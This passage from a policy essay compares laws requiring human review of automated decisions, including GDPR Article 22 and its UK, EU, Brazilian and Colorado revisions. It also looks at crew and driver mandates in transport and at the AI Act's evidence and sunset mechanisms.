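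Mahoney and Thelen expect drift when defenders can block a new law and the existing text leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They expect conversion when the text is loose but defenders cannot block a change. Article 22 fits the first case, because the EU can rarely amend it and "meaningful" involvement is open to interpretation. Directive 3000.09 fits the second. If Congress codified the directive without defining "appropriate," it would mostly replace a risk of conversion with a risk of drift.

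Disputed definitions are another weakness. Just Security describes disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and as long as that continues, officials can exempt a weapon from the senior reviews by classifying it differently. A statute that copied the directive's categories would have the same problem.

Some changes to the GDPR may also happen outside its binding articles. By June 2026, what remained of several of the Commission's reforms had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Recitals influence how courts read a law, and the EDPB can revise its guidance without a vote in Parliament, so people outside the legislature could change what Article 22 requires in practice. Such changes need not weaken the rules. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised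 proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that one revised recital restated, with exceptions, the right not to be subject to automated processing.

The veto points that prevent repeal also make a mandate harder to fix once human review has become a formality. Lawmakers who wanted to give reviewers a minimum time per file would have to go through the same steps as for a repeal, and a minority of governments too small to repeal Article 22 of the GDPR could block the change.

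A court can sometimes restore a rule's effect without new legislation, as long as the rule has not been repealed. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling did this for Article 22 of the GDPR in the Netherlands. If the EU had repealed the article in 2020 because hardly anyone was applying it, the Court would have had no text to interpret.

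## Attempts to loosen the right to human review

In June 2021 a British government taskforce proposed deleting Article 22 from UK law. Britain has since replaced the article with a looser version instead. The EU is still negotiating a milder change. Brazil and Colorado each weakened a right to human review before anyone could use it.

### Britain's retreat from deletion

Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked a taskforce of three Conservative members of Parliament, Iain Duncan Smith, Theresa Villiers and George Freeman, which inherited EU rules the country could usefully drop. Their report argued that Article 22 made it expensive and impractical for companies to automate routine decisions, and proposed replacing it with a test of whether automated profiling served a legitimate or public interest. If ministers found deleting Article 22 too radical, the taskforce wanted them at least to permit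 automated decisions and end human review of them. The taskforce did not base its case on a comparison of the errors that software and human reviewers make.

The government put the idea to a public consultation that September. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, replied that removing the right to human review would not be in people's interest and would probably reduce their trust in AI. Most respondents to the question also opposed removing it. In June 2022 the government dropped the idea and promised to clarify the article instead.

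Parliament never voted on deleting Article 22. The government had a comfortable majority in the House of Commons and could probably have passed the change, so the usual account of veto points doesn't explain its retreat. One reason to give way was opposition in the consultation. Another may have been the UK's adequacy decisions, which the EU had granted only in June 2021, for four years. Deleting the article would have given critics an argument against renewing them.

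The bill that followed in July 2022 would have kept human review for people who asked for it but lifted most of the restrictions on automating decisions. The government paused it during a change of prime minister and introduced a second version in March 2023. That version had passed the Commons and was before the House of Lords when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called an election for July 2024. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves, so the reform failed even though neither House had rejected it.

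Labour won the election and revived the articles on automated decisions in its own bill. Trade unions and digital-rights groups had opposed the Conservative version and had similar objections to this one, but both main parties had now sponsored much the same text. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, four years after the taskforce's report. Ministers of both parties defended the change mainly by saying it would help innovation and growth.

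### What British law kept

Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 5, 2026, reverse the starting point. They permit most significant automated decisions, which Article 22 bans in principle, as long as the organization provides safeguards. It must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest it.

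These safeguards cover every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, including decisions that a law authorizes.

Suppose a British lender uses software to refuse 10,000 loan applications, and 50 applicants ask for human review. The lender no longer needs one of the old exceptions and can rely on its legitimate interest in fast, cheap decisions, provided that the applicants' interests do not outweigh it. It must give information to all 10,000 applicants, but human review only to the 50 who asked. The British rule now comes close to letting a company automate decisions until somebody objects, a reading of Article 22 that the CJEU rejected in SCHUFA.

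The old ban still applies to sensitive data. An insurer may let software alone make a decision based on medical records only if the customer explicitly consents, or if the decision is either necessary for a contract or authorized by law, and the use of the data serves a substantial public interest. The act also bars solely automated decisions that rely on its new list of "recognised legitimate interests," such as preventing crime, for which organizations may use data without weighing the individual's interests against their own.

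Article 22A puts into statute a test that EU regulators had set out only in guidance. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO consulted on draft guidance on the new articles in the spring of 2026. Its approach is close to that of EU regulators. Rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful involvement, so a review by the clerk with 72 seconds per file would fail the test in both the UK and the EU.

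The position of a credit agency whose score nearly always decides the outcome is less clear. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but it does not bind them, because the CJEU issued it after the UK had left the EU's legal system. The duty to consider profiling supports the same conclusion as SCHUFA but does not guarantee it.

Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Reopening the definition used to require a new statute. A regulation takes far less time to pass, and although both houses must approve it, they cannot normally amend it. A later government could therefore loosen the rule considerably by declaring that a light form of review is meaningful, or tighten it by declaring that quick sign-offs are not.

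### What the Commission proposed for Article 22

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 was more modest than the British reform. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposal. The Commission wanted to replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22 but leave the third, which contains the right to human intervention, unchanged. Under either version, the woman in Lyon could still have asked her bank to have a person review an automated refusal based on the contract or her consent.

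In one change, the Commission's version replaced the statement of a right with conditions for when a decision "may be based solely on automated processing," allowing this "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied. That wording expresses a ban at least as plainly as the current one. But it turns the applicant's right into a list of conditions for the bank, which could affect how generously a court reads the article.

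The other change, which could have affected many more decisions, would have applied the exception for contracts whether or not a person could have made the same decision. At present, a bank with loan officers has trouble arguing that it needs software to decide alone. Under the proposal, having those officers would no longer have counted against it. An accompanying recital told companies with a choice of equally effective automated methods to use the less intrusive one, but it did not require them to consider using a person instead.

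Campaigners objected quickly. In February, AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, included the easing of limits on automated decisions in a published list of complaints. Employees can face such decisions when they apply for a job or a loan. The EU's data protection authorities delivered a joint opinion on the package the same month.

### The change that came back in April

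Cyprus chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026. Its first compromise text, dated February 20, deleted both the new wording of Article 22 and the recital. EDRi welcomed this retreat, which lasted two months.

In April the presidency restored a change to Article 22 in a different form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the second compromise text, attributes the new version to demands from "several delegations," without naming them. The presidency kept the ban with limited exceptions and what it called the "rights-based nature" of the article. It moved the statement that a decision need not be one that only software could make from the article to recital 38. Its reason was that companies needed clarification to apply the exception for contracts.

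In the May 21 version, published by the Council of the EU (2026), Article 22 again begins with the individual's right and keeps the existing safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent. The recital in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that a human's ability to make a decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. The controller is the organization responsible for the data, in this case the bank.

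Moving a sentence from an article to a recital weakens it, because a recital cannot override the binding text. The legal test would still be whether automation is "necessary". One bank might receive 40 loan applications a week and have three idle loan officers, while another receives 40,000 and promises customers an answer within a minute. Under Recital 38, neither bank would lose the exception merely because a person could do the work. The larger bank could argue that it cannot keep its promise without software, but the smaller one would need another reason why automation was necessary, which the recital does not supply. A strict court could still rule against the smaller bank, whereas the Commission's version would have given it an argument from the article itself.

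Germany had suggested a different approach in January in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It wanted to exclude small and medium-sized enterprises, low-risk data processing and certain non-commercial activities from the GDPR, as far as higher EU law allowed. Article 22 would no longer have applied to any excluded company, even with its wording unchanged. Refusing a loan is hardly low-risk, but a broad exclusion based on company size could have covered a small lender.

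### What evidence the governments asked for

The Council papers discuss evidence, but not about whether software or people make better decisions. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note of June 11, many governments complained that the Commission had proposed the package without an impact assessment. They were most concerned about the definition of personal data and the rules on cookies. The presidency dropped a plan for browsers to send people's cookie choices to websites automatically, partly because governments lacked evidence of its effects on the economy and fundamental rights.

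The same round of talks left the clarification for automated decisions unchanged. Regulators' narrow reading of "necessary" is one of the main limits on automated lending, yet the presidency defended the change as legal clarification and did not estimate how many decisions would lose their human reviewer or how many more would be wrong. Governments may have thought the change too small to need an assessment, especially once it was only a recital.

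The April note also set three tests for additional amendments that governments had suggested. An amendment had to reduce burdens on companies, leave people's rights and protection intact, and avoid creating new provisions or contradicting existing ones. An amendment to relax human review because trials showed reviewers adding errors would have had difficulty passing the second test, under which less protection counts as a loss regardless of the effect on decisions.

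Privacy campaigners and skeptical governments made a similar complaint about procedure. *AI*, a statement by Max Schrems's Austrian privacy group noyb, objects that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without assessing the effects on fundamental rights. It mainly targets a provision on using personal data for AI, not Article 22. Business groups had the opposite complaint. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Sweden's main business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, says the Council backed away from simplification and took the package in completely the wrong direction.

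### The position in December 2026

Cyprus handed the Council presidency to Ireland at the end of June, before the governments had agreed on a Council position. They reached one on October 21. The last changes Cyprus listed, in a draft of June 22, did not alter Article 22, so the compromise of combining the right with a recital had lasted at least until then. The Irish presidency's announcement and the press coverage focused on personal data, cookies and AI training. White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who promised simpler rules "while maintaining established policy goals."

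The final negotiations must wait for Parliament's position, due in February 2027 according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The EU's heads of government had wanted all such packages agreed by the end of 2026. Members have proposed conflicting amendments. GDPR-OMNIBUS, a site that scores the amendments for privacy, gives its best group scores to the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Left. These scores cover the whole package and reflect the site's own judgment, so they are only a rough guide to who would resist a looser Article 22.

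Article 22 applies unchanged for now. The most important stage so far has been the Council's working group, where officials from the 27 governments removed the Commission's wording and then reinstated part of it. Parliament could still reject the recital or try to restore the original proposal.

### Brazil removes the natural person

Brazil's general data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to request that a natural person review decisions that affected their interests and were based solely on automated processing. It contained no ban like the one in Article 22, so a bank could automate every credit decision, and review on request was the main protection.

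President Michel Temer removed the words "natural person" in the last week of 2018, days before leaving office. He used a provisional measure, which takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it within a few months. When Congress considered the measure in 2019, it tried to restore a duty of human review. Its text would have let the new data protection authority adapt the duty to an organization's size and the volume of data, so a start-up might have had lighter obligations than a national bank.

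President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. He argued in his veto message that human review would hinder many companies' business models, particularly those of start-ups, interfere with credit scoring, and reduce the supply of credit. Consumer and digital-rights groups wanted Congress to override the veto. An override requires an absolute majority in both chambers (257 of the 513 deputies and 41 of the 81 senators), which supporters of human review did not reach.

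The presidential veto therefore ended the right to human review, even though Congress had approved it in 2018 and again in 2019. Defenders of the right in Brazil needed an unusually large majority to keep it, whereas in the EU those who want to remove a safeguard must assemble a majority. The data protection law took effect only in September 2020, so no bank ever had to provide the human review that Congress had first promised.

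People still have a right to a review, but another program may carry it out. Suppose a lender in São Paulo refuses a street vendor a credit card because its software finds no regular salary. The vendor asks for a review, and the lender runs the application through a second model. If the first model used the wrong tax number, the second may well catch the mistake. But if neither model can account for cash income, the vendor will be refused again. The law still lets the vendor ask for the criteria behind the decision, and if the lender withholds them as a trade secret, the authority may audit the system for discrimination.

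Economists could have tested the veto message's claim about the supply of credit with a trial comparing lending, defaults and wrongful refusals with and without human review. The government presented no such trial, and its argument would not have depended on the result, since human review could slow lending even if it made decisions more accurate.

Brazil may yet restore the right to human review. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill that gives this right to people affected by high-risk systems, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Considering the state of the technology could allow the duty to shrink as systems improve, although the bill does not say how good a system would have to be. The bill is still pending in the Chamber of Deputies. Supporters again have the harder task, because they need both chambers to approve the bill and then the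 president to sign it, or enough votes to override another veto.

### Colorado rewrites its act before it starts

Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. The act covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. Someone who received an unfavorable decision could appeal, and the appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible, unless the delay might endanger life or safety.

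This right was broader than Article 22 in one respect. An applicant in Denver could have appealed even if a loan officer had real influence over the decision, as long as AI had been a substantial factor. But the Colorado act did not restrict automation itself. A lender could have used software for every decision if it provided the appeal and met the act's other duties.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and other employers pressed for changes, while consumer and labor groups defended the act. Its main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, withdrew an amending bill in May 2025 for lack of agreement. At a special session in August, a compromise failed over how to divide liability between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them, and legislators agreed only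 to postpone the act to June 30, 2026. In December 2025, President Trump criticized the Colorado act by name in an executive order on state AI laws.

In May 2026, weeks before the new deadline, the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new act drops the broad duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments. It keeps human review after an unfavorable decision, but only where commercially reasonable.

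That qualification could matter a great deal. Suppose an online lender in Denver refuses 30,000 applications a year, and 1,500 applicants ask for a review. If each review costs $40, the total is $60,000. The lender can hire people to read files, so human review is clearly technically feasible, and the 2024 act would have required it. Under the replacement, the lender can argue that $60,000 is too much for small loans with thin profits. A large bank would have a harder time making that argument. The attorney general enforces the act, and until that office or a court explains what is reasonable, companies will largely decide for themselves.

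Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office throughout, so no opposing party could block either the original act or its revision. The start date forced the decision. The stricter act would take effect unless legislators agreed on a change, so its critics had a reason to compromise, and each postponement reduced that pressure. The debate was about discrimination, liability and the cost of compliance. Nobody had data on how reviewers performed under the act, because it had never been in force.

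### Comparing the four cases

Accuracy played little part in the debates over the four attempts. Supporters of looser rules talked about growth, legal certainty or the supply of credit, while opponents talked about trust and rights. Nobody presented lawmakers with a good trial showing that human reviewers make decisions worse, so these cases don't show how lawmakers would respond to one.

The number of veto points also explains only some of the outcomes. It fits Brazil, where a single official could remove the requirement for a human reviewer and its defenders needed absolute majorities to stop the removal. But the British government faced few formal obstacles and still dropped its plan to delete the right before any vote was held. In Colorado, one party controlled every stage of the process but took three attempts to agree on a revision.

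In three of the cases, lawmakers were more willing to give companies more freedom than to abolish human review. Cost may be part of the reason. The lender in Leeds has to pay people to review only 50 files rather than 10,000, so companies gain most of the savings from automation even if the right to a review survives. Cost cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Brazil's government objected to this cheaper kind of review.

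The right to human review may also be easier to weaken before it takes effect. Brazil and Colorado both weakened it at that stage. In Britain and the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR had applied for years before the attempts to loosen it. By then, companies had procedures for handling requests for review, and regulators and campaigners had experience defending the article. People there can still get a human to reconsider an automated decision. But the British and EU rules both began as Article 22, so this comparison rests on three original rights, and only one of them had been in use.

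## How older requirements for a human in control were relaxed

Nobody in the disputes over Article 22 had good figures on how often software and human reviewers make mistakes. Transport officials usually have better figures, because investigators examine the wreckage after crashes. Road and aviation law long required a person, or a certain number of people, at the controls. Lawmakers relaxed some of these requirements, while American railroad regulators wrote a new one. Even with accident data, the result often depended on what officials did when the data were inconclusive.

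### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), signed in Vienna and in force since 1977, sets common traffic rules for the countries that join it. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals at all times.

By 2013 the rule had become awkward for carmakers, because when a car brakes before the driver has noticed an obstacle, it is debatable who is in control. Because of such doubts about driver assistance, the industry's international association, OICA, suggested new wording in *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria then proposed an amendment, which the UN circulated on September 23, 2014, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2016). From March 2016, the convention allowed a system to take over driving tasks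 if it met UN vehicle regulations or if the driver could override it or switch it off.

The UN statement reprinted in International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention* justified the change by predicting that computers would make roads safer, on the grounds that human error causes most accidents. That argument leaves out any new errors computers would make.

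The 2016 amendment was still written for cars with a driver inside. A second amendment, Article 34bis, changed this in July 2022. The convention still contains the sentence requiring a driver, but the article deems that requirement satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the relevant technical rules and national law (UK Government, 2021). The article applies only within the country whose law the system complies with, so a country that does not want driverless cars need not admit them.

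Both amendments took 18 months from circulation to entry into force, which is fast for a treaty. Under the procedure, silence counts as consent. According to Tractatenblad (2021), Article 34bis would pass unless at least a third of the member countries objected within a year, and it would not bind those that objected. A government that does nothing therefore helps to change the convention, whereas a government that abstains in the EU's Council helps to keep an existing rule.

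A UN telecommunications group argued in a report that Article 34bis could have undesirable results, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. But no organized group of drivers stood to lose a job or a right the moment the treaty changed.

The treaty stopped requiring a driver four years before governments agreed on a common safety test, and in the meantime each country decided what proof to require. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system poses no unreasonable risk.

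### The third seat in the cockpit

From 1948, a US rule required a flight engineer, in addition to the two pilots, on transport aircraft certified for takeoff at more than 80,000 pounds. Weight was a crude measure of the crew's workload. A government study in 1964 recommended assessing workload directly, and in April 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight threshold. A manufacturer could now get a large jet approved for a crew of two by showing that two people could handle the work. This history comes from *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

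Even after the rule changed, pilots' unions defended the third cockpit position in their contracts for another 15 years, and arbitrators decided airline by airline. Arbitrators kept three people in the cockpit of United's Boeing 737s in 1970, then allowed two on Aloha's in 1971 because Aloha flew in light traffic and good weather. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike over the third position in 1977, and a presidential board settled the dispute two years later.

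When the FAA certified a new jet, the DC-9-80, to be flown by two people in August 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected strongly. President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to decide whether the FAA had been right. ALPA argued that a third crew member could watch for other aircraft, take over work at busy moments and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and add errors by distracting the other two.

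The task force examined 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980:

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

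Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on Boeing 747s. For crew-related accidents, smaller crews look safer per departure and larger crews look safer per hour. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports, but someone who favored larger crews could have counted hours instead. Boeing and ALPA had each produced a study that favored their own side.

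Some evidence supported the third crew member. In reports of near collisions that three-person crews had spotted in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases. McLucas and colleagues gave this little weight because the reports were voluntary and unverified. They found the two safety records statistically indistinguishable and concluded that a third person "would not be justified in the interest of safety."

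A finding that two-person and three-person crews were equally safe therefore counted against requiring the third crew member. That was reasonable, because two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures, and a large danger would have shown up, though a small one might not have. The task force had those departures to study only because the FAA had relaxed its rule in 1965, which let both kinds of crew operate during the same period.

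*Single-pilot airline operations* reports that two pilots are still the legal minimum for large commercial aircraft, and that in Britain the requirement is in legislation and not merely in a regulator's rules. Airlines and manufacturers have been looking into smaller crews. ALPA, the union that lost the third cockpit seat, now defends the requirement for a second pilot in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024).

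### Two people on a train

American railroads cut their average crew from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, usually an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the train. No federal rule set a minimum crew size. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes how such a rule was later adopted. In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee whether crew size affects safety, but the committee's working group could not agree.

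The FRA proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016. In 2019, under President Trump, it withdrew the proposal because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe, and it tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. An appeals court annulled that decision in 2021. The agency proposed the minimum again in 2022 and adopted it in April 2024, nearly 11 years after the accident.

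The Federal Railroad Administration's data had barely improved, and the agency acknowledged that it could not put a monetary value on the rule's benefits. It relied instead on evidence that did not compare trains with one person and trains with two: research into how crews work together, firsthand accounts of close calls, the growing length of trains, and a rise of more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human factors.

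The FRA's rule allows exceptions to the two-person minimum. Small and regional railroads can keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect, and can start new ones without hazardous cargo, if they notify the FRA and take certain precautions. The largest railroads must submit a risk assessment and get approval, which the FRA grants if it finds the plan "as safe or safer than" a two-person crew. Approved railroads then report their safety data every year. In April 2026 the FRA asked for public comments on a request from First Coast Railroad to run some trains with one person, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

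Railroads sued, and on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority held that an agency may act without "gold-standard quantitative data." Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, wrote that the FRA had not pointed to any accident caused by a train having one crew member instead of two, and that it had ignored the cost of the additional labor. The two opinions conflict less than they seem to, because the majority was deciding whether the FRA had reasoned adequately, which it could have done even if two-person crews are no safer.

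In 1981, officials let airlines drop a crew member after finding no evidence that it made a difference to safety. Officials could not find a difference for railroads in 2024 either, but they required each railroad to keep a crew member unless it could prove it didn't need one. The aviation evidence was stronger, since the task force had millions of flights to compare. Still, both outcomes depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof.

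The largest railroads asked the second Trump administration to repeal the two-person crew rule (FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*), and a Republican congressman introduced a bill to repeal it in September 2025 (Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025)). The administration's lawyers still defended the rule in court. The engineers' union BLET gave the president full credit and said it would now press Congress to put the requirement in a statute so that a later administration could not withdraw it.

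### Driverless cars in California

The United States never joined the Vienna Convention, so California could write its own rules for driverless cars. Since 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received its driverless testing permit in October 2018. It gained permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023 and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

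The best-known crash figures come from Waymo itself. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The result depends partly on which human drivers count as comparable, but a somewhat different choice would be unlikely to erase such a large difference. No study of human review in lending or hiring draws on nearly as much experience.

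However, an average over all those miles is weak evidence about rare situations. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. There were no injuries or collisions, as Waymo noted in a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). But similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, which had evidently not worked.

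The ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem (KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). It applies to the permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so Waymo can presumably still test on freeways with someone at the wheel. Its cars kept driving in cities. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

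The DMV took six days to restore the requirement for a human on one kind of road, and it did not have to decide whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers overall. They may well be, but a construction worker behind a row of cones still faces a particular danger.

### What carries over to loans and weapons

A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, but a wrongly refused loan may leave no trace, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose software approves 9,000 loans and refuses 1,000. The bank will find out how many of the 9,000 borrowers default. To estimate how many of the 1,000 refused applicants it should have accepted, it would have to lend to some of them, chosen at random, and see how many repaid.

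Airlines and banks also have different incentives. McLucas and colleagues observed that airline executives and their families fly on the same planes as everyone else, and that accidents drive passengers away. A bank that refuses a good borrower loses some interest and may never notice. Its managers do not share the applicant's risk, so a regulator has less reason to trust their judgment that nobody needs to review the application.

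Wrongful deaths from weapons are harder to overlook, but outsiders may not learn what caused them, as with the Minab school strike. Waymo's cars also drive the same streets every day, among construction crews who aren't trying to fool them. Weapons face enemies who adapt to deceive them, so a good record in one war may be a poor guide to performance in the next.

The transport rules were also almost entirely about safety. Passengers have not claimed that being driven by a computer insults them, and pilots defended the third seat on the grounds that it prevented accidents. Crash figures could in principle settle a dispute about safety, but not Heyns's objection to machines that kill. Similarly, a lower rate of wrongful refusals would not give a rejected applicant the chance to be heard.

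## Legal designs that would let evidence relax a mandate

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already lift some oversight duties if it has evidence that a use is safe. The clauses that allow this don't name an acceptable error rate, and the Commission appears never to have used them.

### Evidence clauses in the AI Act

Article 6 exempts a system on the high-risk list if it meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Under Article 6(6), the Commission may add or modify conditions by delegated act if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. For example, if studies showed that software for translating job applications never affected who got hired, the Commission could make translation a fifth condition, which would free the software's makers from Article 14's human oversight requirements.

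This power does not cover the most disputed uses. The Commission can change only the four conditions, and it could not exempt systems that profile people, however strong the evidence. Those systems include credit scoring and most CV filtering.

Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove a use from the list only if it finds that the system no longer poses any significant risk and that the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission could remove credit scoring this way, but credit scoring would then be exempt from the Act's rules on data quality, logging and accuracy as well as human oversight. If the Commission concluded only that loan officers add nothing, it could not drop the oversight requirement and keep the other rules. The power added in 2026 can limit Article 14 alone, but it covers only AI in regulated products and does not depend on how well the AI performs.

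Both articles include the condition that protection must not fall. Lawyers could take protection to mean fewer people harmed, in which case dropping a reviewer who adds errors would increase it, or to mean the safeguards a person can rely on, in which case dropping any of them would reduce it. The reference to "health, safety and fundamental rights" fits the first reading better, unless human review is itself part of a fundamental right.

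One criterion for judging risk is whether a human can override the system, so credit-scoring software supervised by an attentive loan officer counts as less risky. But removing credit scoring from the list would end the duty to make overriding possible. The Commission would therefore need to know how risky the software is without the officer, which ordinary records of supervised use don't directly show.

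The Act also allows the Commission to add an exemption when evidence supports it, but requires the Commission to delete one when evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, which keeps the original four conditions and both powers unchanged. But the amendment delayed the articles containing the powers, along with the high-risk duties, until December 2, 2027 for listed uses. The European Parliament and Council granted the powers for five years from August 2024, so 20 months of the first term will remain at that point. The Commission must report on the powers at least nine months before the term ends, when it may have less than a year of experience with the duties. The term then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

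Article 112, which the amendment also did not change, requires the Commission to assess every year whether the high-risk list and the list of banned practices need changing. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. So far, the yearly review's only visible contribution has been to make the Act stricter. The 2026 amendment refers to it when justifying new bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

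The GDPR also requires a report every four years. The Commission published reports in 2020 and 2024 without proposing to loosen Article 22. It proposed doing so in November 2025, without an impact assessment.

### What a regulatory sandbox can test

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Each EU country must have access to one by August 2, 2027, a year later than first planned. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith does not risk fines under the Act.

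The Act's trials are not designed to find out whether a system needs a human overseer, though sandboxes seem a natural place to do so. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), testing in real-world conditions serves to gather reliable data and verify that a system conforms to the Act. A maker of CV software could therefore use a trial to show that recruiters can override a score, without having to examine whether applicants are better off when they do.

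Companies can also test high-risk systems outside a sandbox, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to AI in regulated products. A test may last six months and be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so the testing rules contain their own oversight mandate. Even with the extension, a test is too short to show whether most borrowers repay a five-year loan.

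Still, national authorities must report every year on what they learn from their sandboxes, and may recommend revisions to the Act. If several authorities found that overseers were adding errors, they would report this to the Commission.

### Sunset clauses and experimental laws

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's defenders need a majority to keep it. Otherwise, its opponents would need a majority to repeal it.

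The American ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" shows how much an expiry date can matter. Congress passed the ban in 1994 with a ten-year limit and ordered a study of its effects. In a 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded that renewing the ban would reduce gun violence slightly at best, and perhaps by too little to measure. That March, senators voted 52 to 47 to extend it, but the bill carrying the extension failed, and the ban lapsed in September. If the law had had no expiry date, the same votes and inconclusive evidence would have left the ban in place.

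More often, legislatures renew laws that are due to expire. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, until Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. At the next deadline, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. Earlier deadlines had passed without such information and changed little, which suggests that a sunset clause works best when something makes new evidence public before the deadline.

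Some American states periodically review whether an occupation still needs a license, which is much like asking whether a decision still needs a human. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Frequent reviews can also become routine. Britain's "temporary" terrorism act of 1974 needed regular renewal, and Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. The yearly review of Directive 3000.09 could become routine too, since the president's memorandum sets no standard for the evidence to meet.

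An experimental law goes further than a sunset clause because it creates the evidence. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) describes such laws as temporary departures from existing rules that apply to a limited group or area and end in an evaluation. The Netherlands passed one for self-driving cars. Since July 2019, the law has let the government permit road tests with no driver in the vehicle, which ordinary traffic law did not allow.

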